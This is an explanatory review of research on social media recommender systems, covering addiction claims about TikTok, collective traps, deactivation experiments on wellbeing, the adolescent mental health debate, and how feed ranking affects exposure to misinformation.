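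In the first experiment, 95 people aged 18 to 27 repeatedly chose whether to make an effort to earn time on TikTok or, in a separate session, on Netflix. The researchers used these choices to estimate how much people wanted each reward. The difference in wanting between the two was 0.09 SD, with a range from −0.10 to 0.28, and the data were about three times as likely if there was no difference as if there was one. Relative to how much they enjoyed each one, people wanted TikTok more than Netflix, but this was because they enjoyed TikTok less, not because they wanted it more.

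The second experiment compared 122 people who said they felt addicted to TikTok with 113 who said they did not. Participants worked for normal TikTok in one condition and for a silent, black-and-white version in the other. The groups did not clearly differ in how much they wanted TikTok, though the margin of error was wide enough to include a difference of 0.4 standard deviations. People who felt addicted were no more likely than the others to keep wanting the silent, black-and-white version. They also enjoyed normal TikTok more than the others did, which is not what the theory of fading pleasure predicts.

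These results count against treating TikTok as a drug, but less strongly than they first appear. Spoiling TikTok reduced people's enjoyment by almost one SD but did not change the measure of wanting in the sample as a whole. Everyone may have been acting out of habit, or the measure, which captures a general readiness to accept offers regardless of their size or cost, may not respond much to how good the reward is. In that case, finding no difference between the two groups means less. Netflix is also a demanding comparison, since it recommends programmes and plays the next episode automatically. The experiments tested TikTok as a whole, so they cannot show what any single feature does.

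A personalised feed can also make cutting down harder without any change in the user's brain. If the feed brings a topic back after a lapse, as TikTok's sometimes did in the audit by Kaplan and colleagues, the user faces more temptation even if their self-control is no worse.

### Collective traps

People can use a product too much and still gain from it overall. Allcott and colleagues value the loss from self-control problems at about $4.62 per person over three weeks, which is small compared with what people usually demand to give up a platform. Economists have often treated those sums as evidence that social media benefits its users. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) showed why that inference can be mistaken in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*.

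In 2023, researchers asked American college students how much money they would need to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. They then asked about a planned study in which other students at the same university would deactivate too. Real money was at stake, so students had a reason to answer honestly. The final samples included 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users.

| Average value over four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
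|---|---|---|
| Users leaving alone | Want $55 | Want $47 |
| Users leaving when other participants have been offered money to leave | Want $39 | Want $37 |
| Users, if all participants leave, themselves included | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |
| Non-users, if all participating users leave | Would pay $65 | Would pay $39 |

The cost of being left out explains how the first and third rows can both be true. If a campus where nobody uses TikTok is worth $0 to the average user in the sample, being on TikTok along with everyone else is worth −$24, since that user would pay $24 to end it. Being the only one to leave would make the user another $55 worse off, at −$79, so the user stays despite preferring that TikTok did not exist. The $55 measures how much worse it is to be the only one without TikTok, rather than how much good TikTok does the user. Students who did not use TikTok reported a similar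 cost, since they would pay $65 on average for the others to leave.

Nobody in this example lacks self-control or misjudges the choice. As with the two newspapers that both turned to angry headlines, each person does the best they can given what the others do, and all end up worse off. A voluntary pact to leave might not last, because users would still value access after others had been asked to leave, as the $39 in the second row shows, and so each would have a reason to break the pact.

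*How do social media platforms trap users in networks* (Donaldson, 2026) concludes that a platform can keep its users without addicting them, as long as leaving is worse than staying. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) points out that a company could even increase demand by making life less pleasant for people without an account.

Compulsive use and collective traps can also occur together. The researchers asked users who would rather live without the platform why they still used it. On Instagram, 76% mentioned a fear of missing out and 11% mentioned addiction. On TikTok, where friends matter less to the feed, the figures were 40% and 33%.

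Users disagreed considerably. About 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would pay for everyone to leave, so on Instagram the trap applies to a large minority. When the researchers asked a simpler question with no money involved, 33% of TikTok users and 57% of Instagram users preferred a world without the platform. The two questions rank the platforms in opposite orders, so the experiment does not reliably show which is worse.

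Only about half of the active users agreed to take part, and those who refused probably valued the platforms more. The researchers never carried out the campus-wide deactivation because they did not recruit enough students at any university. But respondents who were asked the same questions about map apps placed a clearly positive value on everyone keeping them, so the results for social media do not simply reflect a dislike of phones or a quirk of the method. The experiment measured the value of whole platforms, and a platform with a chronological feed could trap people in the same way if all their friends were on it.

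### The dispute over the word "addiction"

Questionnaires modelled on addiction can make ordinary behaviour look like illness. In Allcott and colleagues' sample, 84% of people often or always showed at least one of the milder signs of addiction, and 41% at least one of the more severe signs. The milder signs included checking one's phone immediately on waking, which more than 70% did often or always. Few of these people would meet a clinical standard that also requires serious harm to their daily lives.

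Anderson and Wood (2025) studied more than 1,000 Americans and concluded that excessive Instagram use is mostly habit, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *Adults who use Instagram a lot overestimate its “addictive” nature* (2025). Frequent users tended to overestimate how addicted they were, which made self-control harder and increased guilt. Nautilus' *You may not need to slow your scroll* describes the first of their two studies, in which 380 adults who used Instagram at least monthly answered questions about symptoms such as withdrawal and conflict with the rest of their lives. Anderson and Wood suggest that people may have picked up the idea of addiction from the media, which often use the word when discussing social media.

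The addiction label may itself do harm. A person who believes an app has taken over their brain may see little point in turning off its notifications or moving it off the home screen, although either could weaken a habit. Mislabelling can also lead to the wrong treatment. Gunschera and colleagues warn that treatments based on drug addiction, such as complete abstinence, may not suit people whose problem works differently.

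But people can also be too confident about controlling their use. The control group in the 2020 experiment repeatedly underestimated their app use over the next three weeks by about 4%, even after a reminder of their recent use. Someone can believe they are addicted and still expect to use the apps less next week. Telling them they only have a habit might reassure them without helping them stop.

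The main reply to the critics is that a product can harm people who fall well short of the clinical criteria doctors use to decide who needs treatment. Forty-eight unwanted minutes a day, for example, add up to about twelve full days a year. Gunschera and colleagues accept that people who feel unable to control their use suffer real distress and may need support. As Allcott and colleagues report, jurors in Los Angeles held Meta and Google liable for negligent design in March 2026, although neither diagnostic manual lists social media addiction.

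This reply is right about diagnosis, but it leaves open which features are at fault. A feature that keeps people watching may be addictive or just good. Allcott and colleagues propose in their 2026 brief that a feature is addictive if users would choose in advance not to have it, even though they use it in the moment. Researchers could test autoplay by this standard, much as they tested time limits, by asking people on Sunday whether they wanted it on for the coming week and how much they would pay to get their choice. If many people paid to switch it off, and those who had it on anyway watched for longer, autoplay would count as addictive. If they paid to keep it, the longer viewing would be better evidence that they enjoyed it.

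## Effects on wellbeing

How a feature affects people's mood is a separate question from whether they want it. Someone might pay to switch off autoplay and feel no happier, or insist on keeping it and sleep badly as a result. Studies of mood fall into three types. In some, people leave a platform, but leaving Instagram removes friends' photos, private messages and the ranked feed all at once. In others, people use the platform less, perhaps one hour a day instead of three, but the product stays the same. Only studies that give people different feeds on the same platform isolate the effect of ranking. Most of the evidence comes from the first two types, so it can show that a platform makes people unhappy without showing that its recommender does.

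### Leaving Facebook and Instagram

In a deactivation experiment, researchers pay randomly chosen users to leave a platform and compare them with users who stay. For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2019), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues recruited 2,743 American Facebook users in autumn 2018 and asked how much they would have to be paid to leave the site for four weeks. The 61% who wanted less than $102 entered the experiment. Those who left scored 0.09 standard deviations (SD) higher on an index of wellbeing than those who stayed. Their life satisfaction was 0.12 SD higher, and their anxiety and depression were each about 0.1 SD lower. Participants also reported their mood by text message during the four weeks, and these reports showed no significant change.

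Leaving Facebook freed about an hour a day. People spent more time with friends and family, and more time watching television alone. One participant went back to reading books and playing the piano. Another, a self-described introvert who relied on Facebook for company, felt cut off. Those who left also knew less about current events, by 0.19 standard deviations, twice the gain in wellbeing.

About 80% of those who left said the break had been good for them. Yet the median user had asked for $100 to go without Facebook for a month, and four weeks away reduced the amount users asked for to stay off another month by at most 14%. The fear of being left out, which the experiment on collective traps measured, may explain part of this gap. People may also value things that wellbeing surveys don't measure, such as keeping up with relatives.

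*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports a far larger study, run during the 2020 US election campaign with Meta, which owns both platforms. The researchers enrolled 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, and paid 27% of them $150 to deactivate their accounts for the six weeks before the election. The rest received $25 to deactivate for only the first of those weeks, so the two groups had similar reasons to expect an effect. Afterwards, participants said how often in the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious.

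| Effect of the longer deactivation | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Overall emotional state | +0.060 SD | +0.041 SD |
| Happiness | +0.064 SD | +0.044 SD |
| Improvement in depression | +0.039 SD | +0.026 SD |
| Improvement in anxiety | +0.028 SD | +0.024 SD |
| Daily time on the platform | −37 minutes | −20 minutes |
| Daily time on all phone apps | −9 minutes | No clear change |

On average, these effects are equivalent to 3.8% of people saying they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes". The Facebook result is statistically solid, but the Instagram result was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes they tested.

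In the Instagram experiment, users who left the app spent all the time they saved on other apps, such as TikTok and YouTube (last two rows of the table), so many of them had swapped one recommender for another. The experiment therefore measured how much worse Instagram is than its substitutes. If several platforms are equally bad for people, leaving any one of them will appear to have almost no effect.

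The participants were adults, and fewer than 1% of the people Meta invited completed the study. It also took place around the election, when the control groups felt 0.07 to 0.09 SD worse than before or after it, so the break may have protected people mainly from election news. The effect was not significantly larger among politically active users, which counts somewhat against that explanation. Several of the researchers worked for Meta, but the unpaid academics had the final say over the analysis and Meta could not block publication.

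### Meta's internal research

Lawyers for US school districts suing Meta and other platforms say that Meta also ran a deactivation study, according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025). In the 2020 project, code-named Mercury, Meta and the survey firm Nielsen found that people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. The lawyers allege in a court filing that Meta then called off further work and told staff that hostile media coverage had tainted the findings. One researcher insisted that the effect on social comparison was causal, and another employee likened keeping quiet to tobacco companies hiding what they knew about cigarettes. LegalReader's *Lawsuit* (2025) reports that the lawyers also accuse Meta of lying to Congress about what it knew.

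Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, replied that the company stopped the study because its method was flawed, and that the lawyers relied on "cherry-picked quotes and misinformed opinions". Meta asked the court to strike the underlying documents, which were not public when the filing appeared. Without a sample size or an effect size, nobody outside the case can judge the method, so the filing is better evidence of what Meta knew than of Facebook's effects on people. The direction of the result is unsurprising, since the much larger study Meta helped run in the same year also found improvements.

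*Social media is harming adolescents* (Haidt and Rausch, 2026) cites surveys of Instagram users from earlier leaks. In one, across six countries, a third of teenage girls said Instagram made their body image problems worse, and 22% said it improved their body image. In another, of 50,590 users, 37% of teenage girls said they often or always saw posts that made them feel worse about their bodies, compared with 26% of users overall. These answers deserve attention, but people are not reliable judges of what causes their moods, and neither survey compared Instagram users with non-users.

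### The smaller trials

A meta-analysis combines the results of many trials into one average. Most recent ones on social media report improvements of roughly a fifth of a standard deviation:

- Burnell, Meter and colleagues (2025), in *The effects of social media restriction*, combined 32 articles covering 5,544 people who limited or gave up social media, and found that wellbeing improved by 0.17 SD.
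- Liu, Mohamad and colleagues (2025), in *Am I Happier Without You?*, put the gain from a "detox" at about 0.23 SD.
- May, Malouff and Meynadier (2025), in *Reducing Social Media Use Decreases Depression Symptoms*, found a 0.25 SD fall in depression in ten trials with 1,491 people.
- *Effect of Social Media Constraints on Mental Health*, a June 2026 analysis of 35 studies and 7,160 people, gives 0.22 SD for depression, 0.19 for anxiety and 0.36 for wellbeing, with large differences between studies.

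The main exception is *The effects of social media abstinence on affective well-being and life satisfaction* (2025). PsyPost reports that it found no significant change in pleasant feelings, unpleasant feelings or life satisfaction. The paper covered only people who gave up social media completely, some for a single day. May and colleagues also found no clear benefit from abstinence alone, but they did find one from limiting use, so cutting down may suit people better than stopping.

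The small trials report effects about three times as large as the 2020 election study did. One likely reason is selective publication. In a trial with 70 people per group, the measured difference usually has to be at least 0.33 SD to be significant. If the true effect is 0.06 SD, most such trials will find no significant effect, and those that do will exaggerate it more than fivefold. The estimates from seven earlier experiments that Allcott and colleagues compared with their own ranged from 0.02 SD in a trial of 151 people to 0.47 SD in one of 140.

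Publication bias may not be the whole explanation, since May and colleagues adjusted for it and still found an effect of 0.25 SD. Many of the small trials restricted several platforms at once, which left participants fewer substitutes. Most also recruited students, who may be more affected than middle-aged Facebook users. But participants know they have cut down, and people who volunteer for a detox probably expect to feel better.

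### Facebook's arrival at US colleges

Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004 and reached other American colleges in stages, until anyone could join in September 2006. In *Social Media and Mental Health*, Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022) matched its arrival dates at 775 colleges with seventeen rounds of a national student health survey. In a hypothetical example, depression rises from 25% to 28% at a college that has just got Facebook, and from 25% to 26% at a college still waiting for it. They would attribute the extra two points to Facebook, assuming that depression would otherwise have changed by the same amount at both colleges.

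Using this method, Braghieri and colleagues found that Facebook's arrival worsened an index of mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, equivalent to a rise of two percentage points in the share of students with depression. The effect grew with the length of exposure. It was larger for students who lived off campus, came from poorer families or did not belong to a fraternity or sorority. Students also changed their beliefs about how much their peers drank, but not about their peers' use of other drugs, which fits what people posted at the time. The researchers concluded that Facebook harmed students by making it easier to compare themselves unfavourably with others.

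The study of Facebook's arrival at colleges avoids some weaknesses of the deactivation experiments because it measured the effect on a whole community, over several terms, among young people who had few similar sites to switch to. But colleges did not receive Facebook at random, and the product barely resembled its successors. *thefacebook and mental health trends* (2023) points out that it had profiles and lists of friends but no feed of content. If the study's estimate is right, a social network can harm mental health without a recommender. Part of the harm that people attribute to today's algorithms may therefore come from seeing other people's lives, in whatever order they appear.

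### Changing only the feed

Few trials have varied the feed and then asked people how they felt. The experiment with nearly 5,000 X users found no detectable effect of the algorithmic feed on wellbeing. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge, which tested alternative rankings on several platforms, found no detectable effect on wellbeing either.

The trials behind these null results could have missed a small effect. A trial with 2,500 people in each group can reliably detect a difference of about 0.08 SD, or about 0.06 SD if a baseline survey predicts the later answers well. Leaving Facebook altogether improved people's emotional state by 0.06 SD. If ranking accounted for half of that, an experiment the size of the one on X would probably miss it. It would be much less likely to miss an effect of 0.2 SD on the average user, so its null result is evidence against the more dramatic claims about algorithms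 and mood.

Ranking could also affect mood by keeping people online longer. If a better-targeted feed added ten minutes a day, and each minute did as much harm as a minute of Facebook appeared to do in 2020, mood would fall by about 0.016 standard deviations. A trial would need about 60,000 people in each group to detect that effect.

Of the experiments that altered people's feeds, the one that hid toxic posts had the largest effect on mental health. Symptoms worsened by more than twice as much as people's emotional state improved when they left Facebook in 2020. The estimate for hiding toxic posts is much less precise because it comes from a far smaller sample, but it suggests that a feed's content can affect mental health.

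### The dispute over adolescents

None of the trials in Burnell and colleagues' meta-analysis recruited schoolchildren, and the average participant was 23, but the fiercest debate is about teenagers. Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist who wrote *The Anxious Generation*, argues with Zachary Rausch, the psychologist Jean Twenge and others that social media has caused serious and widespread harm to adolescents. Candice Odgers, Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski, who also study young people and technology, think the evidence for such harm is much weaker than Haidt and the others claim.

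Haidt and Rausch ask separately whether social media is safe for teenagers now and whether its spread caused the decline in teenagers' mental health after about 2012. They consider the second question harder. Platformer's *What a big study of teens says about social media* observes that the two sides have lately been arguing about different things, one about safety and the other about measurable effects on whole populations.

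Between 2015 and 2018, the life satisfaction of 15-year-olds fell significantly in 40 of 47 countries and territories, according to figures that Haidt and Rausch cite. Loneliness at school rose in 34 of 35 countries between 2012 and 2018. Smartphones became common in the same years. Over a longer period, however, the World Happiness Report (2026) finds that people under 25 are happier than they were twenty years ago in 85 of 136 countries, while in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand their ratings of their lives have fallen by 0.86 points out of 10. Phones spread almost everywhere, so anyone who blames them for the decline has to explain why it was concentrated in some countries. Teenagers in those countries may use phones differently, or rising incomes may have hidden the harm elsewhere.

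A 2019 study by Orben and Przybylski of more than 350,000 adolescents found that digital technology use explained 0.4% of the variation in wellbeing, about as much as eating potatoes did. In response, Haidt and Rausch cite a British study of 10,904 children aged 14, in which those who spent five or more hours a day on social media were about twice as likely to be depressed as those who spent less than an hour.

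These findings differ less than they seem to. Haidt and Rausch note that a large review by Jeff Hancock and colleagues, often cited as showing no association, found a correlation of 0.01 between social media use and general wellbeing but 0.13 with depression. A correlation of 0.13 explains less than 2% of the variation. But if a tenth of teenagers are depressed and both measures follow bell curves, it also implies that about 13% of the heaviest-using quarter are depressed, nearly double the 7% of the lightest-using quarter. Much of the remaining disagreement is about which outcomes to count. Haidt and Rausch have a good reason to look at depression separately, since that is what they claim social media causes, though anyone who checks enough subsets of the data will find some with larger associations.

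Wellbeing does not always fall steadily as social media use rises. Another chapter of the World Happiness Report found that in most regions, girls who did not use social media were the most likely to be completely satisfied with their lives, but in some regions heavy users were more likely to be completely satisfied than moderate users.

Social media use and depression may be linked partly because unhappy teenagers use social media more. Odgers wrote in *Nature* in 2024 that, where studies find associations over time, they suggest that young people with existing problems use social media more or differently. Haidt and Rausch answer that the three studies Odgers cited do not show this. They point to one that followed 6,595 Americans aged 12 to 15, in which heavy use predicted later symptoms, and to another in which increases in use preceded increases in depression. They accept that some studies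 find effects in both directions. *Does Social Media Use at One Time Predict Teen Depression*, published on Haidt's site After Babel, compares the two possible directions of cause using six longitudinal studies.

Following people over time cannot establish whether social media use lowers wellbeing, because something else may cause both changes. A teenager whose parents separate in spring might spend the summer on TikTok and become depressed in autumn. The two large deactivation studies allow survey-based estimates to be compared with experimental results in adults. In 2018, the correlation between Facebook use and low wellbeing implied an effect of about 0.23 SD, whereas the experiment found 0.09. In 2020, estimates from following the same people over time were wrong in unpredictable directions and sometimes had the wrong sign. These errors count against confident claims from either side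 that rest on surveys.

Haidt and Rausch cite a trial in which 220 distressed people aged 17 to 25 either cut social media to an hour a day for three weeks or carried on as usual. Those who cut down became less depressed and anxious and slept better. Haidt and Rausch criticise an earlier meta-analysis by the psychologist Christopher Ferguson, which found an average benefit of 0.088 SD that was not statistically significant. When other researchers separated the trials by length, breaks of under a week made people feel worse by 0.175 SD and longer ones made them feel better by 0.156 SD. Brief breaks may cause something like withdrawal, but Burnell and colleagues found no consistent pattern by length.

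Both sides can cite the same meta-analysis. Burnell and colleagues say their results give "only weak support" for restricting social media, while Haidt and Rausch call the analysis one of the most rigorous and stress how consistent the improvements were. They calculate that a benefit of 0.22 SD would cut clinical depression by about a third. On the scale they use, moving everyone up by that amount reduces the share of people below the line for probable depression from about 7.7% to 5.0%. With the 0.060 SD from the 2020 Facebook study, the share would fall only to 6.8%, a reduction of about a ninth. Neither effect size comes from a trial on adolescents. The British government has tested restrictions on 13- to 17-year-olds, including a limit of 15 minutes a day, but Savanta's *Social Media Intervention Research 2026* (2026) is a qualitative study, so it provides no effect size.

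Haidt and Rausch ask readers to decide on the balance of probabilities, as in a civil trial, and say they are arguing for the prosecution. In their view, wrongly delaying accounts until 16 would do little harm, while wrongly declaring social media safe would be a catastrophe. Whether a delay would do little harm depends on how much teenagers would lose. In a survey they cite, 74% of American teenagers said social media made them feel more connected to their friends' lives, 63% said it gave them a creative outlet, and 52% said it made them feel accepted or supported. A quarter of girls and 14% of boys said it harmed their mental health. Haidt and Rausch set the benefits aside because teenagers would report benefits from alcohol too. That is fair when judging whether a product is dangerous, but a government considering a ban also has to weigh the benefits teenagers would lose.

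Odgers made this point in an April 2026 TED talk, which Platformer's *Why social media bans are gaining steam* describes as an argument against the growing number of bans. According to UC Irvine's *Candice Odgers takes on the teen mental health panic with data*, she argued that the picture of a lost generation matches neither the data nor what teenagers say about their own lives, and that adults who focus only on phones will miss what young people need.

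Expert bodies have not resolved the dispute. *Translating scientific evidence into effective policies for health and technology requires care* (Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski, 2026) compared three prominent reports on social media and adolescents. The reports cited similar types of research, but fewer than 1% of their sources overlapped, and they reached different conclusions.

### One teenager leaving, or all of them

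Critics of Haidt often argue that if social media had caused a large decline in mental health, quitting should bring a large improvement. Felton (2026) objects in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms* that quitting for three weeks doesn't reverse the effect of having joined. A girl who has spent two years comparing herself with influencers may keep doing so after she closes her account. A longer break might help her more, or any improvement in her mood might fade as the novelty wears off.

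The number of people who quit matters even more. Suppose a class of thirty used to spend afternoons together and now spends them online, which lowers everyone's mood by 0.2 SD, whether or not they have an account. If one girl quits, she avoids some painful comparisons, which raises her mood by 0.05 SD, but she misses the group chat, which lowers it by the same amount. A trial that pays her to quit will find no effect, although each student would gain 0.25 SD if everyone quit and the afternoons resumed. Felton lists other ways social media can affect people who don't use it: friends show them posts, distress spreads from one person to another, and institutions adapt to a world in which nearly everyone is online.

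Leaving together could also be worse than leaving alone. Someone who leaves alone can still hear about parties from friends who stayed, and would lose that if they left too. Felton therefore claims only that the trials are little evidence against social media having caused the decline, not that it did. For the same reason, the trials are a poor basis for Haidt and Rausch's estimate of what would happen if everybody cut down. A better test would assign whole schools at random, so that friends leave together. The college study is the closest to this. Its estimate is about 40% larger than the effect of leaving Facebook in 2020, but the users and the product had both changed too much by then for a fair comparison.

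### Who is affected most

A small average effect can conceal serious harm to a few people, as the calculation with a susceptible 3% showed. Some of the studies found signs of this. In the 2020 experiment, leaving Instagram improved the emotional state of women aged 18 to 24 by 0.111 SD, while no other group of Instagram users showed a clear effect. The researchers had not planned that comparison, and the differences between groups fell just short of statistical significance. In the college study, the students predicted to be most vulnerable, based on age, sex and similar characteristics, were more likely to be diagnosed with depression and take antidepressants after Facebook arrived.

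Other results are evidence against a vulnerable minority. In 2020, leaving did not benefit people who started out unhappier than average significantly more than happier people, or heavy users significantly more than light ones. But comparing two halves of a sample can easily miss a small group. If 3% of Facebook users had improved by one standard deviation, and all of them had come from the unhappier half, the two halves would have differed by only 0.06 SD. Even with nearly 18,000 people completing it, the Facebook study would have had about a one in two chance of detecting that difference.

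## How ranking affects the spread of misinformation

Averages can also hide a heavily affected minority in research on misinformation, which means false or misleading factual claims, whether or not the person spreading them intends to deceive. In 2020 the typical American Facebook user saw very little from sources known for publishing falsehoods, while several million users saw a great deal. Arguments about the subject often run together four questions:

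- How much misinformation does a platform carry?
- Who sees it?
- How much of that exposure does the ranking cause?
- Does seeing it change what people believe or do?

A platform could carry many false posts that hardly anyone sees. Its ranking could also promote falsehoods mainly to people who already believe them, which would raise exposure without changing what many people believe.

### Labelling by claim or by source

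Researchers label misinformation in two main ways. They can rely on fact-checkers, who examine particular claims, or list websites and accounts that repeatedly publish falsehoods and count everything from those sources as misinformation. Fact-checkers have time for only a fraction of what circulates. A source list covers far more, but it includes a hoax site's accurate stories and misses a false story in a respected newspaper. Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024) note in *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* that source lists can therefore overestimate exposure to falsehoods, while fact-checks can underestimate it.

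The measured share of misinformation can vary widely depending on how it is defined. In the first three months of 2021, widely shared links about COVID-19 vaccines received 2.7 billion views on Facebook in the United States. Links that fact-checkers had flagged received 0.3% of those views, while links to low-credibility websites received 5.1%, or 17 times as many, according to MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024).

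Estimates of how much misinformation people see also depend on the total researchers compare it with. Posts by a Russian influence operation reached as many as 126 million Americans on Facebook before the 2016 election, but Budak and colleagues point out that these posts made up 0.004% of what Americans saw in the news feed. Around that election, untrustworthy sites received 5.9% of Americans' visits to news sites. Another study, which also counted television, estimated that fake news sites made up 0.1% of Americans' media diet.

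European figures look much worse, but they are shares of posts on selected topics, not of whole feeds. Science Feedback, a fact-checking organisation, and its partners sampled these posts in France, Spain, Poland and Slovakia, giving more weight to posts with more views. *What our first measurement says about disinformation on major platforms in Europe* reports that misinformation made up about 20% of the sample on TikTok, 13% on Facebook and 2% on LinkedIn. By October 2025 the TikTok figure had risen to about 25%, according to Science Feedback's *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2026). If the selected topics made up a tenth of what people see on Facebook, the 13% found there would amount to 1.3% of the feed.

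### Who sees it

A few users account for most of the exposure to untrustworthy sources. In one of the studies that Budak and colleagues review, 1% of Twitter users accounted for 80% of exposures to links from untrustworthy websites around the 2016 election.

Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues (2026), in *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020*, had data on every active American adult on the two platforms. They counted a source as untrustworthy if Meta had given it at least two strikes for misinformation, based on fact-checkers' ratings. These sources supplied 1.1% of what the median user saw on Facebook and 0.1% on Instagram (AdNews, *STUDY*, 2026). On Facebook, 23% of users, or 53 million accounts, received 80% of the exposure. The most exposed 2.5%, nearly 6 million accounts, got at least 14% of their feed from these sources.

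Many heavy consumers look for this material. Most exposure in 2020 came from sources users had chosen to follow. Budak and colleagues cite similar evidence from YouTube, where 41% of views of far-right videos began with a link from outside the site. When Parler, a far-right social network, went offline in January 2021, its users' consumption of fringe content did not noticeably fall, because they moved to similar sites.

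Kurek, Budak and colleagues (2025), in *Follow Nudges without Budges*, tested whether people who follow spreaders of health misinformation would follow a better source if offered one. They bought advertisements on X that invited these users to follow either the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) or a team of scientists who explain health research. Only about 1% of 28,582 showings led to a click. The researchers could count new followers only for the scientists, who gained three from 14,471 showings. The experiment did not include ordinary users, who might have ignored the advertisements at a similar rate.

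Following a source is also an imperfect sign of demand. Platforms recommend accounts as well as posts, so an earlier recommendation may have led someone to the source they now follow. In the experiment on X, the algorithmic feed had lasting effects on whom people followed, which suggests that this happens.

### Why false posts might rank well

An invented story can be as surprising or upsetting as its writer likes, because it doesn't have to match what happened. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) cites earlier research in which false news was more novel and emotionally arousing than true news, and misinformation sources on Facebook drew more engagement than their follower counts would suggest. If a ranking algorithm predicts high engagement with a false post, it will show the post to more people, some of whom will share it again.

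However, people do not seem to favour falsehoods in every way. In *The clickbait paradox*, Vijaykumar asked 203 adults how they would respond to mock posts. They said they were less likely to engage with false posts than with true ones, and less likely to engage with clickbait. The exception was sharing, where falsehood made no clear difference. Survey answers are weak evidence of what people do while scrolling, but sharing matters most here because it shows the post to a new audience as well as affecting its score.

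Public sharing is also a poor guide to what people read. Budak and colleagues cite a Facebook study in which fake news sites received 7.0% of clicks on links that had been publicly shared at least a hundred times, but 2.5% of clicks in representative data. A ranking algorithm trained only on widely shared links would therefore use data that overstates fake news's share of clicks nearly threefold.

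Ceylan and Wood (2026), in *From Likes to Trusts*, argue that likes reward people for sharing whatever gets attention, accurate or not, and that algorithms then show well-liked posts to more people. After collecting enough likes this way, a person may start to share out of habit, without considering whether a story is true. Reminders to think about accuracy might then have little effect on the people who share most. Ceylan and Wood propose changing the reward so that people learn whether others trust what they post.

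Li and Gao examined how these reactions count in X's formula. Among tweets about the 2024 US election, they matched some that linked to low-credibility sites with others that linked to mainstream news, based on total engagement. The last row of the table shows the average counts multiplied by Twitter's 2023 weights of 13.5 for a reply, 1 for a retweet and 0.5 for a like.

| Average per tweet | Mainstream link | Low-credibility link |
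|---|---|---|
| Likes | 8.0 | 8.1 |
| Retweets | 3.2 | 3.7 |
| Replies | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| Points at the 2023 weights | 36 | 29 |

The real formula uses predicted probabilities rather than counts, but it also favoured the mainstream tweets because it gave replies a high weight. Li and Gao object that enough retweets and likes can make up for a tweet's lack of replies. They simulated a rule that cuts the score of any tweet likely to draw few replies or quotes. At a demanding setting, this reduced low-credibility tweets' share of exposure by about 8%. Of 2,083 alternative sets of weights, 74% improved the position of low-credibility tweets relative to mainstream ones.

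The proposed rule treats replies as a sign of thought, but people also reply to posts that infuriate them, so the rule might hold back some false stories and promote more quarrels. Li and Gao also kept their simulated users' behaviour fixed, so none of them learned to write posts that attract replies.

### Audits of the algorithm's part

An audit of a ranking algorithm needs a baseline to compare against, and the results depend on which one it uses. *Evaluating Twitter's Algorithmic Amplification of Low-Credibility Content* (Corsi, 2023) analyzed 2.7 million tweets about COVID-19 and climate change from two weeks in January 2023. Tweets linking to low-credibility sites got more impressions than other tweets with similar engagement or from accounts with similar numbers of followers. In Li and Gao's data from 2024, low-credibility tweets got about a third as many impressions on average as mainstream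 ones. Both findings can be true, since mainstream outlets tend to have more followers.

Comparing tweets with similar engagement can mislead, because engagement depends on impressions. Suppose mainstream tweets get one like for every 50 impressions and low-credibility tweets get one for every 100. A mainstream tweet with ten likes would then have about 500 impressions and a low-credibility tweet with ten likes about 1,000, even if the algorithm treated them identically. The comparison by number of followers avoids this problem, but it cannot separate the algorithm's effect from that of users' retweets.

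Comparing two feeds for the same account gives cleaner evidence of ranking's effect. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) ran 1,120 accounts on X for 24 days from the 2024 US election. A language model controlled each account, playing one of 14 invented personalities based on census and political survey data. For each post, it decided whether to like it, follow its author, read the replies or move on. Across more than 200,000 exposures, the algorithmic feed contained more toxic, polarising, political and right-leaning content than the chronological one. The audit shows that X's ranking changes what people see, but not that it promotes falsehoods, because the researchers did not measure misinformation and a toxic post can be accurate.

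A chronological feed, which critics often propose as a remedy, can show users a larger share of content from untrustworthy sources. This happened on Facebook in 2020, when researchers moved some users to a chronological feed. A likely reason is that Facebook's ranking demoted some of these sources, and a chronological feed does not. A chronological feed also gives more space to pages that post often. If a hoax page posts twenty times a day and a newspaper's page posts five times, a follower of both will find four hoax posts for every newspaper post.

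A larger share of posts from untrustworthy sources doesn't necessarily mean more total exposure to them, because people tend to spend less time on a chronological feed. Someone who sees 200 posts a day, 2% of them from untrustworthy sources, sees four such posts. If a chronological feed raises the share to 3% but the person sees only 130 posts, the total is still about four. The effect of switching also depends on whether the platform's previous ranking demoted unreliable sources or ignored reliability.

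### Does exposure change beliefs?

Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they cut the untrustworthy content in some participants' feeds by about 70% for three months around the 2020 election. AdNews reports that more than 15,000 users took part and that the cut had no significant effect on any of ten planned outcomes, including belief in false claims, trust in the media and polarisation. The same was true of people who had previously seen the most untrustworthy content.

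That is good evidence against large, quick effects on individual beliefs. But participants could still hear the same claims from friends, politicians and television, and three months may be too short to undo beliefs formed over years. UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026), a commentary by a misinformation researcher, warns that platforms may use the study to exonerate themselves. Meta paid part of the study's costs but, as with the 2020 deactivation study, could not block publication.

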